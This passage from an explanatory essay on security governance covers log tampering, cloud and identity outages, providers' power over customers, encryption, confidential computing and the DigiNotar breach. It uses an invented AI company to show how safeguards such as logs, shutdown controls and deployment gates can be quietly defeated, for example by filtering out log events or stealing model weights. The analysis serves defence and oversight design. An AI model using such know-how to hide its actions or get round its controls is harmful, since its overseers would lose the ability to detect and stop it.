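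Filtering out some events is harder to detect than stopping the log entirely. Suppose a system sends 50,000 events an hour and an administrator filters out only his own 40. The total falls by 0.08%, far less than it normally varies from hour to hour, and the regular signal still arrives. A company can watch for changes to the filters, but only if a different administrator controls the log of those changes. It can also compare the system's log with one kept by another system, as with forged logins.

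The alarm also needs a recipient who is free to act on it. Berulis also alleges that the agency's head of IT security decided in late March to report the matter to the government's cyber incident team, and that an instruction then came from above to drop the report. If this is true, a working alarm would have alerted the IT staff sooner, but their superiors could still have stopped them from reporting the problem.

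### A copy outside the organisation

An organisation's own log account offers limited protection against its leaders, because they can give orders to the account's administrators. An outside party can instead hold a live copy that receives each event as it happens. If the system sends its records only once an hour, an intruder may have up to an hour to delete them at the source before they are copied.

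GAO had no such copy when it audited DOGE teams at six other agencies. Its *DOGE* (2026), published in September, reports the results. Two of the agencies did not respond to GAO's questions about access to their systems. Four let DOGE teams into more than 23 systems, but GAO could not determine from what those agencies provided how much access the teams had, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. GAO maintains that the law entitles it to the information, but it did not get the records during the 18-month audit because the agencies still held them.

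A lawmaker can also try to discourage the destruction of records. *House Democrat Urges Labor Agencies To Preserve Records* (Morse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the senior Democrat on a House committee urged the Labor Relations Board and other agencies to preserve their records, warning that officials who unlawfully destroyed documents could face criminal penalties. The warning may deter officials, but it does not create a second copy of the records.

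Outside copies have a serious drawback, which is that logs can contain secrets. The Labor Relations Board's systems hold confidential information about people who want to form unions, and a copy of detailed logs would be another place to steal it from. One compromise is to give the outsider only a fingerprint of each batch of records, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. The outsider can then prove that a batch is missing or altered, but cannot restore it or say what was in it. (Transparency logs, which the web's certificate authorities use, go further and publish the records themselves.)

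| Failure | Separate log account | Write-once storage | Silence alarm | Live outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event never recorded | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Recording switched off | Helps if the switch is there too | No help | Detects it | Reveals the gap if somebody looks |
| Records deleted or expired early | Keeps a copy | Prevents it until the lock ends or the account closes | Little help | Keeps a copy |
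| Only the subject reads them | Helps if its staff read them | No help | No help | Helps if the outsider reads them |

No technical change to log storage can fix the problem in the first row. Someone other than the system's administrator has to decide which events the system records, then test that it records them, for example by performing a harmless action and checking that it appears in the log.

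### What a surviving log can do

Even a perfect log records an action only after it happens. If Ubiquiti had kept a complete external copy of its logs, Sharp could still have downloaded and published the data. But the company might have identified him within days and kept him off the repair team, perhaps before the ransom note and the false news stories.

Evidence also deters some people more than others. A developer who could be fired or prosecuted has good reason to fear a record he can't erase. An intruder working for a foreign government may not care if the victim learns which agency was responsible after the theft has succeeded.

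Logs can help stop a theft in progress only if someone reads them in time and has the power to act. Cloudflare disabled an intruder's service account 35 minutes after an alert, but a thief can copy a lot of data in that time. The responder also needs a shutdown control that the intruder has not already disabled.

In the invented AI company, if the log were held separately, the identity administrator would need help from someone who could defeat it to steal the weights without being detected. The smallest disabling set for a hidden theft would therefore rise from one person to two, but it would remain one for a theft he did not mind anyone discovering.

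## What fails when the shared root is down rather than stolen?

An intruder who captures an identity provider can use every safeguard that relies on it. If the provider stops working, nobody can use those safeguards, and even the people who would repair the provider may be locked out. An outage therefore exposes the same dependence as an intrusion. Companies also explain outages quickly. Facebook published its account of the 2021 failure the next day, and Cloudflare published its account of the 2025 failure the same evening.

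### Repair tools that needed the broken network

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than seven hours, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. Facebook (2021) attributed the outage to a maintenance command that was meant to assess spare capacity but cut the connections between all its data centres. Facebook's tool for checking such commands before they run, in effect a deployment gate for network changes, had a bug that let this one through.

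A second safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, which translate web names into numerical addresses. Each site stops advertising itself to the internet if it loses contact with the data centres, because that normally means its own connection is faulty. With the whole network down, every site lost contact and stopped advertising itself at once, so nobody could find Facebook's servers.

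Facebook's engineers normally reached the data centres over the network that had failed, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. A separate network for emergency access was also down, and Facebook did not explain why. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict entry procedures and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. Data Center Dynamics reported that employees also could not get into their offices or use a Facebook-based security login. Facebook's own account mentions access problems only at the data centres.

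Facebook thought the delay was an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That is reasonable for a social network, but it would be harder to defend if the equipment behind those doors included the only way to stop a dangerous system.

### A policy that reached every region within seconds

Google Cloud's Service Control checks whether requests to Google's interfaces comply with each customer's quotas and policies. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, which looks like good protection against a common-mode failure.

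According to Google's incident report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata, Google added new quota checks on May 29, 2025, and released the code one region at a time. The gradual release did not reveal a fault in the code because the faulty part would run only when a particular kind of policy arrived. On June 12 Google added such a policy, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google shares quota policies worldwide, and this one "was replicated globally within seconds" (report quoted in Willison, 2025). Service Control then crashed in every region.

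The regions had separate programs and databases but shared the policy data. Google released the code gradually, which protected against faults that appeared as soon as the code ran, but it had no similar delay for the data that triggered this fault.

In its first notice, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), Google put the outage's duration at three hours. Google bypassed the faulty check, and most regions recovered within two hours. One large US region took longer because its policy database became overloaded.

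BTW Media pointed out that Google infrastructure services already running were not directly affected. The failure was in the control plane, so customers had trouble changing anything. A customer whose emergency plan was to start new servers in another region would have needed the same failing interfaces.

### Customers who could not leave

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a size limit, and the software that routes customers' traffic failed. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, according to the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06, nearly six hours after the start.

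Customers who wanted to switch Cloudflare off had to log in to its dashboard. The dashboard mostly worked, but its login page included Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, which had failed in the same outage. Most customers who were not already logged in could not log in from 11:30 to 13:10. They had trouble again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that many websites could not move away from Cloudflare because they could not reach the dashboard, or because Cloudflare also ran their DNS.

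Some customers bypassed Cloudflare during the outage, but they lost its filtering. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites appeared to have done this for about eight hours. He said attackers could have noticed the change in public DNS records, and he advised those companies to look for intruders who had stayed after the filtering returned. He did not report any confirmed break-ins.

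Cloudflare hosts its public status page on another company's systems so that the page will survive a Cloudflare outage. During one outage, the page also failed by coincidence, which led some staff to suspect an attack on both.

### A shared login configuration in 2026

A Microsoft outage that began on August 31, 2026 is a closer example of a shared identity failure, because the fault was in the login system itself. According to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?*, Microsoft traced it to "a core authentication configuration used by multiple Microsoft 365 services". The fault disrupted Defender XDR (which detects attacks), Purview (which monitors how staff handle sensitive data) and the administrators' console, as well as email.

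IT-Administrator's *Microsoft kämpft weiter mit den Folgen der Störung* (2026) reported that administrators had trouble logging in to the console and that Defender produced authorisation errors. Purview's alerts fell behind, and Microsoft expected to need another 24 to 48 hours to catch up. Availability was above 99% by September 2, but Suped, an email company, says the incident ended at 10:00 UTC on September 3, nearly three days after it started. During the worst of the incident, an intruder already inside a customer's tenant would have faced weaker detection, late alerts and administrators who could not reliably log in to respond.

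| Outage | Duration | Shared component | What failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | More than 7 hours | Internal network, then DNS | Remote access and repair tools |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 3 hours in Google's first notice | Policy data for Service Control | Interfaces for changing cloud systems |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Nearly 6 hours, about 3 for most traffic | Traffic-routing software | Dashboard login |
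| Microsoft 365, August 2026 | Nearly 3 days, with most users recovering sooner | Authentication configuration | Administrators' console, attack detection, data alerts |

A larger Microsoft outage, on November 12, 2026, was mainly a cascade. A hidden defect made some servers unresponsive, and Microsoft's systems spread the problem by moving their traffic to healthy servers. A mechanism for containing such failures also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). McCallion's *Microsoft 365 outage* reported that the outage affected the Microsoft 365 administrators' console but not the one for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Because the consoles were separate, at least one kept working.

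### Fail-closed and fail-open

Designers must decide in advance what a safeguard does when the system it relies on doesn't respond. A fail-closed safeguard denies every request, while a fail-open safeguard allows requests through.

During Cloudflare's 2025 outage, its Access service, which companies use to control logins to their own applications, failed closed, so people whose login failed never reached the application. Its email filter kept delivering messages with less accurate spam detection, which is closer to failing open. For some customers, an older version of the routing software kept scoring visitors but wrongly gave everyone a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against automated visitors blocked real people.

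A third option is to keep using the last answer. People who had already logged in through Access could carry on working. This also lets an intruder with a stolen session carry on, and the old answer becomes less reliable as conditions change. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost its connection to a control device and at first carried traffic normally, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). Eleven minutes after engineers identified the fault, the network's layout changed, traffic took poor routes, and customers began to lose data in transit.

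When its log is unavailable, a system can either fail closed and stop, or fail open and keep running. Failing closed lets anyone who can break the log stop the system, while failing open lets people act without a record. For ordinary work, it is better to store events locally and send them later, as long as the local store is hard to alter. Alerts may then be delayed, as they can be in Purview, and an alert that arrives two days late cannot stop a theft that takes an hour. A company could therefore refuse the few most dangerous actions, such as copying a model's weights, until it can record them elsewhere.

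A deployment gate should usually fail closed, since the existing version can keep running while the new one waits. Urgent repairs are an exception. Cloudflare ended its outage by distributing an earlier version of the faulty file, and a gate that refused every change would have prolonged the failure. One solution is to let engineers return to a recently approved version without a new approval. The company has to limit how far back they can go, or an intruder could restore an old version with a known security flaw.

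A shutdown control is different because "access" means the ability to stop something. If the stop button needs a login and the login system is down, the button fails closed and nobody can stop the system. The button should therefore accept a credential that it can check without the login system. Designers can also make the system stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, but then any outage of the service that grants permission shuts the system down. Facebook's DNS sites worked roughly this way when they withdrew from the internet. Shutting down in every outage may be acceptable for an experimental AI model but not for one that a hospital depends on.

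### Emergency accounts

The design of an emergency account depends on which failure the company expects. If a mistaken access rule has locked out the company's administrators, an account exempt from that rule is enough. If the identity provider is down, an emergency account in the same tenant is probably useless, because it logs in through the same service. Microsoft's provider, then called Azure AD, had outages in September 2020 and March 2021, as Redmond Channel Partner (2021) reported. To reach a safeguard during such an outage, the company needs a local account that the safeguard can verify without the identity provider.

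The company must store the credentials somewhere it can reach during the outage, such as on a hardware key in a safe. It can't rely on a password manager that opens through single sign-on, or on a safe behind a door whose lock checks staff badges against the same directory. Keeping the key and its PIN in separate safes, with different custodians, prevents one person from using the account alone. Because several people may share the account, its log entries won't show who used it, so the company also needs a record of who opened the safes.

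Somebody has to test the account regularly, because keys break, custodians resign, and new access rules can accidentally cover an account that was supposed to be exempt. The test should cut off the normal login system, not just check that the password works. Facebook ran drills that took whole data centres or regions offline, and it credited those drills with its smooth restart in 2021. But it had never simulated losing the network that connected all its data centres.

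Any use of the emergency account should also set off an alarm, which has to reach people by a route that still works during the outage. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reported that an outage blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured. An emergency account whose alarm goes only to company email has the same weakness.

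Even a well-kept emergency account is a second root of authority. It has the powers of the administrator it replaces but is exempt from some of the checks that protect the administrator's normal login. Adding one at the invented AI company would have the same effect as appointing a second identity administrator.

### More ways in, or more ways to be locked out

Suppose a safeguard accepts logins from one identity provider, which is down for 10 hours a year and has a 1 in 200 chance of being captured each year. The company adds a second login route with the same figures, and the two fail independently.

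| Arrangement | Time locked out per year | Chance that an intruder can get in |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 10 hours | 1 in 200 |
| Either of two routes is enough | About 41 seconds | About 1 in 100 |
| Both routes are required | About 20 hours | 1 in 40,000 |

A second way in nearly eliminates lockouts but doubles the risk of intrusion. Requiring both routes makes intrusion far less likely and doubles the time that legitimate staff are locked out. With a single root, one failure is total, and every recovery route that a company adds to avoid this is another route for an intruder. (Quorum approval can fall between the two if it needs only some of the group.)

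A company can choose differently for each safeguard. If an intruder can use a shutdown control only to stop the system, a second access route is probably worth the risk. A day's delay in reaching the weights does much less harm than a theft, so requiring both routes makes more sense there.

The figures are invented, and the 41 seconds assumes that the two routes fail independently, which Facebook's main and emergency networks did not. A second identity provider can also be weaker than the first. Cisco Duo's *Why single-IdP dependency is your biggest identity risk* recommends a second provider with equally strong login checks but advises against a third, because complexity leads to configuration mistakes. Cisco sells this kind of service, so its warnings about drawbacks are more persuasive than its case for buying one.

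Replacing keys to protect against theft can also cause outages, because every dependent system must accept the change. The Stack reported that an accidental automatic key replacement in Microsoft's cloud for US government customers left its management gateway unable to fetch the policies that determine who has access.

The table also treats outages and intrusions as unrelated, which is reasonable for accidents. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributed most of that year's major incidents to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. But an intruder who knows that a company switches to a weaker login during an outage has a reason to cause one. The intruder could then use the emergency account while staff expect its alarm to go off.

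## Does the cloud provider hold authority over its customers' safeguards?

In the Google Cloud and Microsoft outages, a fault on the provider's side left customers unable to use some of their own safeguards, and the customers could not fix it. Those outages were accidents, but a provider could cause the same failure on purpose, and so could an intruder who stole the provider's signing key or found a flaw in its login service. The provider therefore holds authority over its customers' safeguards, and customers can take back only part of it.

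### Above the Global Administrator

Global Administrator is the highest role in a Microsoft tenant, but it exists only as a setting in software that Microsoft writes, runs and can change. The provider also stores the customer's logs and approval rules, usually runs the service that holds the customer's encryption keys, and signs the tokens that let the customer's staff in. It can therefore operate, configure, grant rights over and recover all of these safeguards.

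If the hypothetical AI company runs all four of its safeguards in one cloud, the provider belongs on all four lists of who could defeat a safeguard alone, along with the identity administrator. Splitting the administrator's job among five people would not remove the provider from any list. A chart of roles would omit the provider, because nobody at the company granted it a role.

Large cloud providers have thousands of staff and limit what any single engineer can do to a customer's systems, so a dishonest engineer might need several colleagues' help. The provider therefore has its own smallest disabling set, which may be quite large. Customers can't work it out because they don't know who inside the provider can approve what, so they have to count the provider as one member of their own set.

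### One key for everybody's mail

In May and June 2023 an espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email in Microsoft's cloud using tokens it had signed itself. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, linked the group to the Chinese government. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

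The SolarWinds intruders had to steal a separate signing key from each victim, but Storm-0558 needed only one because the key belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft had created it in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn its staff that an old key was still in use.

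A key for personal accounts should not have opened business mailboxes. But customers had asked for one place where their software could look up valid keys, so Microsoft published the personal and business keys together. It did not adequately update the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds apart, and the mail service accepted both. With the stolen key, the group could have opened almost any mailbox in Microsoft's business email service worldwide. Microsoft thinks the group did not use all of this access because it wanted to lower the risk of detection.

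Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had no crash dump containing the key and told the Board so in November, but it did not correct its public statement until March 12, 2024. The Board considered an unexplained theft far more serious than an explained one, because the victim can't tell whether it has closed the gap.

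The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On June 15 its security staff noticed odd access to its mail systems, and the next day they saw several warnings from "Big Yellow Taxi", an alert they had written to detect programs opening mailboxes in unusual ways. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft then supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

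CISA later concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. But Microsoft had not collected the log for customers without the licence, so the Commerce Department had entries only from after Microsoft switched the feature on. British investigators, who also lacked the log, spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft's early advice had led them to suspect that tokens had been stolen from them. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and some of them mistook its warnings for spam. Microsoft's product decisions thus determined what evidence existed, and the victims depended on Microsoft to interpret it.

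### Flaws in the login service

An outsider could get in without stealing a key if the login service accepted the wrong tokens. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found such a flaw (CVE-2025-55241). *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that Microsoft's services used special internal tokens to act for users when communicating with each other. An old programming interface did not properly check which tenant these tokens came from. Someone with their own tenant could have acted as any user, including a Global Administrator, in almost any other tenant.

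Customers could not have protected themselves. The tokens bypassed the tenant's access policies, so rules about hardware keys and managed laptops did not apply. Requesting a token created no log entry, and even if it had, the entry would have been in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's. Reading a victim's directory through the old interface was not logged either. Changes usually were logged, but under a real administrator's name.

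Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) gives it the maximum severity score of 10. According to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise*, neither Microsoft nor Mollema found evidence that anyone had exploited it. Probably no one did, since few intruders with such access would stop at reading directories. But that conclusion rests largely on Microsoft's internal records, which customers can't inspect.

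In August 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw with a score of 10, which could have let an outsider run code inside Entra ID without logging in. Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild* described it as reportedly exploited, but Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Entra ID Flaw that Could Allow Remote Code Execution* says Microsoft later clarified that it had no confirmed exploitation. Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything. In SC Media's *Microsoft patches flaw in Entra ID identity software*, an expert named Sotnikov said customers should not take such a notice as "proof that nothing happened inside your tenant".

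Attackers did exploit a smaller flaw that year in Entra Connect Health, a Microsoft service that monitors customers' own login servers. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026), Microsoft introduced the flaw on July 23, discovered it on November 9 and fixed it on November 19. The attackers read the email addresses of technical contacts and details such as a tenant's name and licence type. Microsoft said the flaw had not exposed passwords, tokens or valid keys, and it found no changes to customers' settings. It has not said how many tenants the attackers reached.

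The direct damage was therefore small, although the addresses would help impostors who target administrators by phone and email. Even a customer who had configured everything correctly lost the information, and learned of the loss only when Microsoft sent a notice.

### When the provider itself acts

In May 2024 UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computing because Google Cloud had deleted it. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), its staff had used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds in early 2023 and left one field blank. The tool defaulted to a one-year term, and when the term ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud. Google normally warns customers before deletions they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no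 warning.

UniSuper kept duplicates to protect against outages. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said it had copies in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. Google later wrote that the incident affected two zones in one region, so the copies may have been closer together than the first statement suggested. Either way, both copies belonged to one subscription. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reported that UniSuper planned to start restoring members' services on May 9, with balances initially ten days old.

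A provider can also suspend a customer's account. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google's automated system did this incorrectly and without notice, as part of an action against many accounts. Google restored access to the account within 20 minutes, but restoring the disks, networks and databases took most of the night, and the outage lasted about eight hours. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported that Railway's customers could not retrieve their own backups during that time.

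This account comes mainly from Railway. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) said the suspension followed "suspicious activity", but InfoQ found no public explanation from Google. Providers have good reason to suspend accounts quickly, because criminals also rent servers, but an automated system that suspends accounts will sometimes suspend the wrong ones.

Governments can also pressure providers. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. *Life under sanctions* (2026), an article on the website JusticeInfo, cites an Associated Press report that Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss service.

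Who disconnected him is in dispute. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. That statement does not specify who made the decision. A Microsoft witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that the court had made it. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft then apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence, but maintained that the court had made the decisions about its users' access.

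heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* cites a German magazine report that Microsoft's lawyers had found a way to avoid repeating the episode. They concluded that Microsoft only supplies a technical platform, so customers must decide which of their employees may use it. If Microsoft keeps to this, sanctioned people at other organisations may keep their accounts. But it is a legal position that Microsoft or a court could change, and Microsoft's technical power to close an account is the same as before.

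A provider can judge a customer's conduct without reading its data. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so in 2025 it reviewed the Israeli defence ministry's use of its services. It said it had relied on its own business records, including financial statements and messages, and had not opened the ministry's content. The ministry could not have hidden those records by encrypting its data.

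### Who holds the encryption keys?

Customers who worry about their provider usually think first of encryption. A cloud storage service typically encrypts each file with a separate file key, then encrypts that key with a master key. How well this protects customers from the provider depends on where the master key is kept.

The customer can keep the master key in the provider's key service and control who may use it. The customer can see when somebody uses the key and destroy it to make the files unreadable. But the provider's login system still determines whether a request comes from an authorised person. Storm-0558 would have got past this encryption, because a mail service decrypts messages for anyone whose token it accepts.

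The customer can instead keep the master key outside the cloud, on its own equipment or with another company. The provider then has to send each encrypted file key to the customer's key manager to be decrypted. It can no longer read stored files without asking, and the customer gets a log of requests that the provider can't edit. The customer can compare that log with the cloud's own records, much as a company can compare two login logs to find forged tokens.

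Under this arrangement, the key manager often relies solely on the provider to identify who is making a request, so it can't distinguish a forged administrator from a real one. Once it grants a request, the provider's machines hold both the file key and the readable file. The customer also takes on new risks, because nobody can open the files while the key manager is down, and losing the master key means losing the data.

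Encrypting files before uploading them avoids both weaknesses, because the provider never receives a key. This works well for backups but not for data that the cloud has to process, since an ordinary server can't search encrypted mail or run a model whose weights it can't read.

Encryption does not prevent deletion either. Google's system could have deleted UniSuper's files just as easily if UniSuper had held every key.

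### Hardware that keeps the host out

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a rented machine is using it. It relies on a processor that keeps some secrets from the company that owns the server, and it works roughly like this:

1. The customer starts a virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the provider's software cannot read.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded.
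3. It signs the fingerprint with a secret attestation key, which the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer's key manager, outside the cloud, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Only then does it release the key to the data.

The provider's administrators can no longer read the data by inspecting the machine's memory, and they can't swap in different software unnoticed, because the fingerprint would change. The check also improves on an ordinary external key, because the key manager no longer relies only on the provider to identify what is requesting the key. This advantage disappears if the customer lets the provider's own service do step 4.

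The provider can still switch off or delete the machine, and it can see how much traffic goes in and out, and when. The customer has also added a new root of authority, the chip manufacturer, whose signature the key manager accepts without further check.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that by attaching equipment to a server, they could bypass confidential computing protections that are supposed to hold even against the server's owner. In some of these attacks, they recovered attestation keys. Someone with such a key can forge proof that approved software is running on protected hardware, just as someone with an identity provider's signing key can forge a login.

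Chip makers generally say that their confidential computing designs do not cover attackers with physical access. But the provider's staff have physical access, and many customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from the provider. Still, a remote intruder like Storm-0558 can't attach equipment to a server, and a dishonest technician would have to find the right machine and tamper with it unnoticed. Confidential computing is therefore good protection against a provider's administrators and remote intruders, but weaker against a provider that is determined to read the data or has been ordered to by a government.

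### A second provider

A copy with another company protects against deletion. UniSuper had backups with a second provider, which minimised data loss and sped up recovery, according to the joint statement. Google later reported that backups in its own storage service had also survived, so the second provider may not have been essential, though UniSuper could not have known that in advance.

Railway's experience shows that using a second provider may not prevent an outage. It ran customers' applications on Google Cloud, on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware, with redundant connections between the three. But the list of where each application was running came from a service hosted on Google Cloud. When the rest of the network's temporary copies of that list expired, visitors could no longer reach applications on Amazon's or Railway's machines, although the applications were still running.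 Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Railway would remove this dependency and keep Google Cloud only as a backup.

Logins can create the same dependency. If staff log in to the second provider's console through the first provider's identity service, an intruder who takes over that service gets into both providers. Separate passwords may not be enough, because the second provider will probably email password resets, and the first provider may host the mailbox.

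In SecurityWeek, Rob Demain, whose company e2e-assure sells security services, recommends using several cloud providers in response to the flaw Mollema found. This would have helped only with systems that did not use Entra ID for logins. A second provider would also hold another copy of the data that a thief could steal, so the customer should encrypt that copy and keep the key elsewhere.

### Sovereign clouds

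Some governments and companies want a cloud that a foreign provider, or its government, can't control. Providers offer them separate clouds, often called sovereign clouds, with their own data centres and staff. A local company runs some of these using the provider's technology under licence, and a local subsidiary of the provider runs others. Khan's lost mailbox strengthened demand for such clouds. According to heise online, Germany's digital state secretary, Thomas Jarzombek, cited the case as a reason for more "digital sovereignty", and a Dutch member of the European Parliament called for an independent European cloud.

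Separate signing keys limit how far an attack spreads, but they do not remove the underlying flaw. Microsoft's existing national clouds sign tokens with their own keys. Mollema thought it unlikely that his attack could have crossed from the public cloud into one of them, though he had no access to a national cloud and could not test this. He thought the attack would probably have worked between two tenants of the same national cloud, since they share the same software.

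Legal separation is harder to achieve. US law can require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad, so a subsidiary gives weaker protection than an independent operator. Even an independent operator needs the original provider's updates. If the provider stops sending them, the cloud keeps running but becomes less secure over time. A tampered update could also get in, as the one from SolarWinds did. The customer also depends on the local operator and its government, which a European ministry may prefer but a journalist investigating that ministry may not.

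| Defence | Power it takes from the provider | Power the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Customer controls a key in the provider's service | Reading files after the customer destroys the key | Reading, changing, deleting, suspending |
| Master key outside the cloud | Reading stored files without asking | Reading files in use, deleting, suspending |
| Encryption before upload | Reading the files at all | Deleting, suspending |
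| Confidential computing | Reading data in use by ordinary means, swapping software unnoticed | Deleting, suspending, physical attack |
| Second provider | Destroying the only copy, stopping the only service | Reading whatever it still hosts |
| Sovereign cloud | Signing tokens for it, running it day to day | Supplying the software |

These defences do little to protect an approval rule. If a deployment gate runs as an ordinary service in the provider's cloud, whoever controls that cloud can record an approval that no reviewer gave. External keys hide the model and a second provider preserves a copy of it, but neither stops the gate from accepting the false approval.

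### Would customers be safer on their own?

The case for large providers is strong. They can afford specialists whom a hospital or a town council could not, and they can fix a flaw for everybody at once. Microsoft closed the flaw Mollema found worldwide in three days, and customers did not have to do anything. When Microsoft disclosed the flaw in its federation server in July 2026, attackers were already exploiting it, and each company had to install an update on its own machines.

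A company that leaves the cloud and runs its own login server usually still runs a vendor's software on it and has to trust that vendor's updates.

The Storm-0558 findings support both sides. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and it took the 2024 breach of Microsoft's corporate email as a sign that the weaknesses remained. But it also found that other large cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. So a large provider can protect its keys well, though its size does not guarantee that it will. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* soon after the Board's review that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to repair old weaknesses.

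The argument also depends on whose risk is counted. Suppose 10,000 organisations each run their own login server, and intruders capture 1% of the servers every year. That makes 100 victims a year. Now suppose all 10,000 rent logins from one provider, which loses control of its service once in 1,000 years. The average falls to 10 victims a year, but all 10,000 organisations become victims at once. Each organisation cuts its own risk tenfold, so it is right to move. However, a government that depends on all 10,000 now faces the new risk that a single event could hit all of them.

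The figures are invented, and they make the provider look better than it should because they leave out mistakes in a customer's own tenant, which renting does not prevent. They are also based on the assumption that an intruder would use the access against every customer, whereas Storm-0558 chose 22 organisations. That selectivity would not protect a customer that a foreign intelligence service particularly wants to read, because it would be among those chosen.

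Customers also can't easily tell a careful provider from a careless one. The Board noted that providers do not always publish flaws that customers don't need to fix, and it recommended that they disclose more and supply basic security logs at no extra charge. Microsoft took a step toward more disclosure with its notice about the August 2026 flaw, which it said was only for transparency. Better logs would not reduce a provider's authority, but more customers could notice when somebody else was using it, as the State Department did.

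## What do certificate authorities show about making authority public?

Outsiders can rarely see how a cloud provider uses its authority over its customers. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, used to be just as opaque. In 2011 an intruder took over one of them and issued false certificates, and the public didn't find out until seven weeks later. The main web browsers now reject certificates without evidence that they have been published, so anyone can look up what an authority has signed.

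### One weak authority is enough

When a browser opens a bank's website, it has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, which ties its web address to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority signs the certificate and is supposed to check first that the applicant controls the address, for example by having them place a random value in the address's DNS records.

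Browsers and operating systems come with a root store, a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. Each authority on the list is a root of authority for the whole web, including sites that have never dealt with it. If an authority in another country signs a certificate in the bank's name, the certificate will pass an ordinary signature check.

Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities. Each year an intruder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of capturing each of the 99 careful ones, and a 1 in 50 chance of capturing the careless one. The chance that at least one is captured is about 3%, and the careless one accounts for two-thirds of it. A bank that buys its certificate from the best of the 100 still faces that 3%. Each extra authority adds risk because an intruder needs to capture only one, whereas safeguards placed one behind another protect a system because an intruder has to get past all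 of them.

An impostor also has to intercept the victim's traffic, which is hard for most criminals but easier for someone who controls a country's network.

### The DigiNotar intrusion

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It signed certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for the Dutch government's online services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated a 2011 intrusion into DigiNotar's network for the security company Fox-IT. Their report, *Black Tulip* (2012), found that the intruder first got in on June 17 and issued the first false certificate on July 10.

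The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates for websites belonging to Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and others. Somebody used one of the Google certificates to intercept traffic in Iran, where people trying to reach Google could end up on impostor pages. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered this certificate, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others it sampled belonged to relay services that hide a user's location. The count is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several can share an address and one person can use several.

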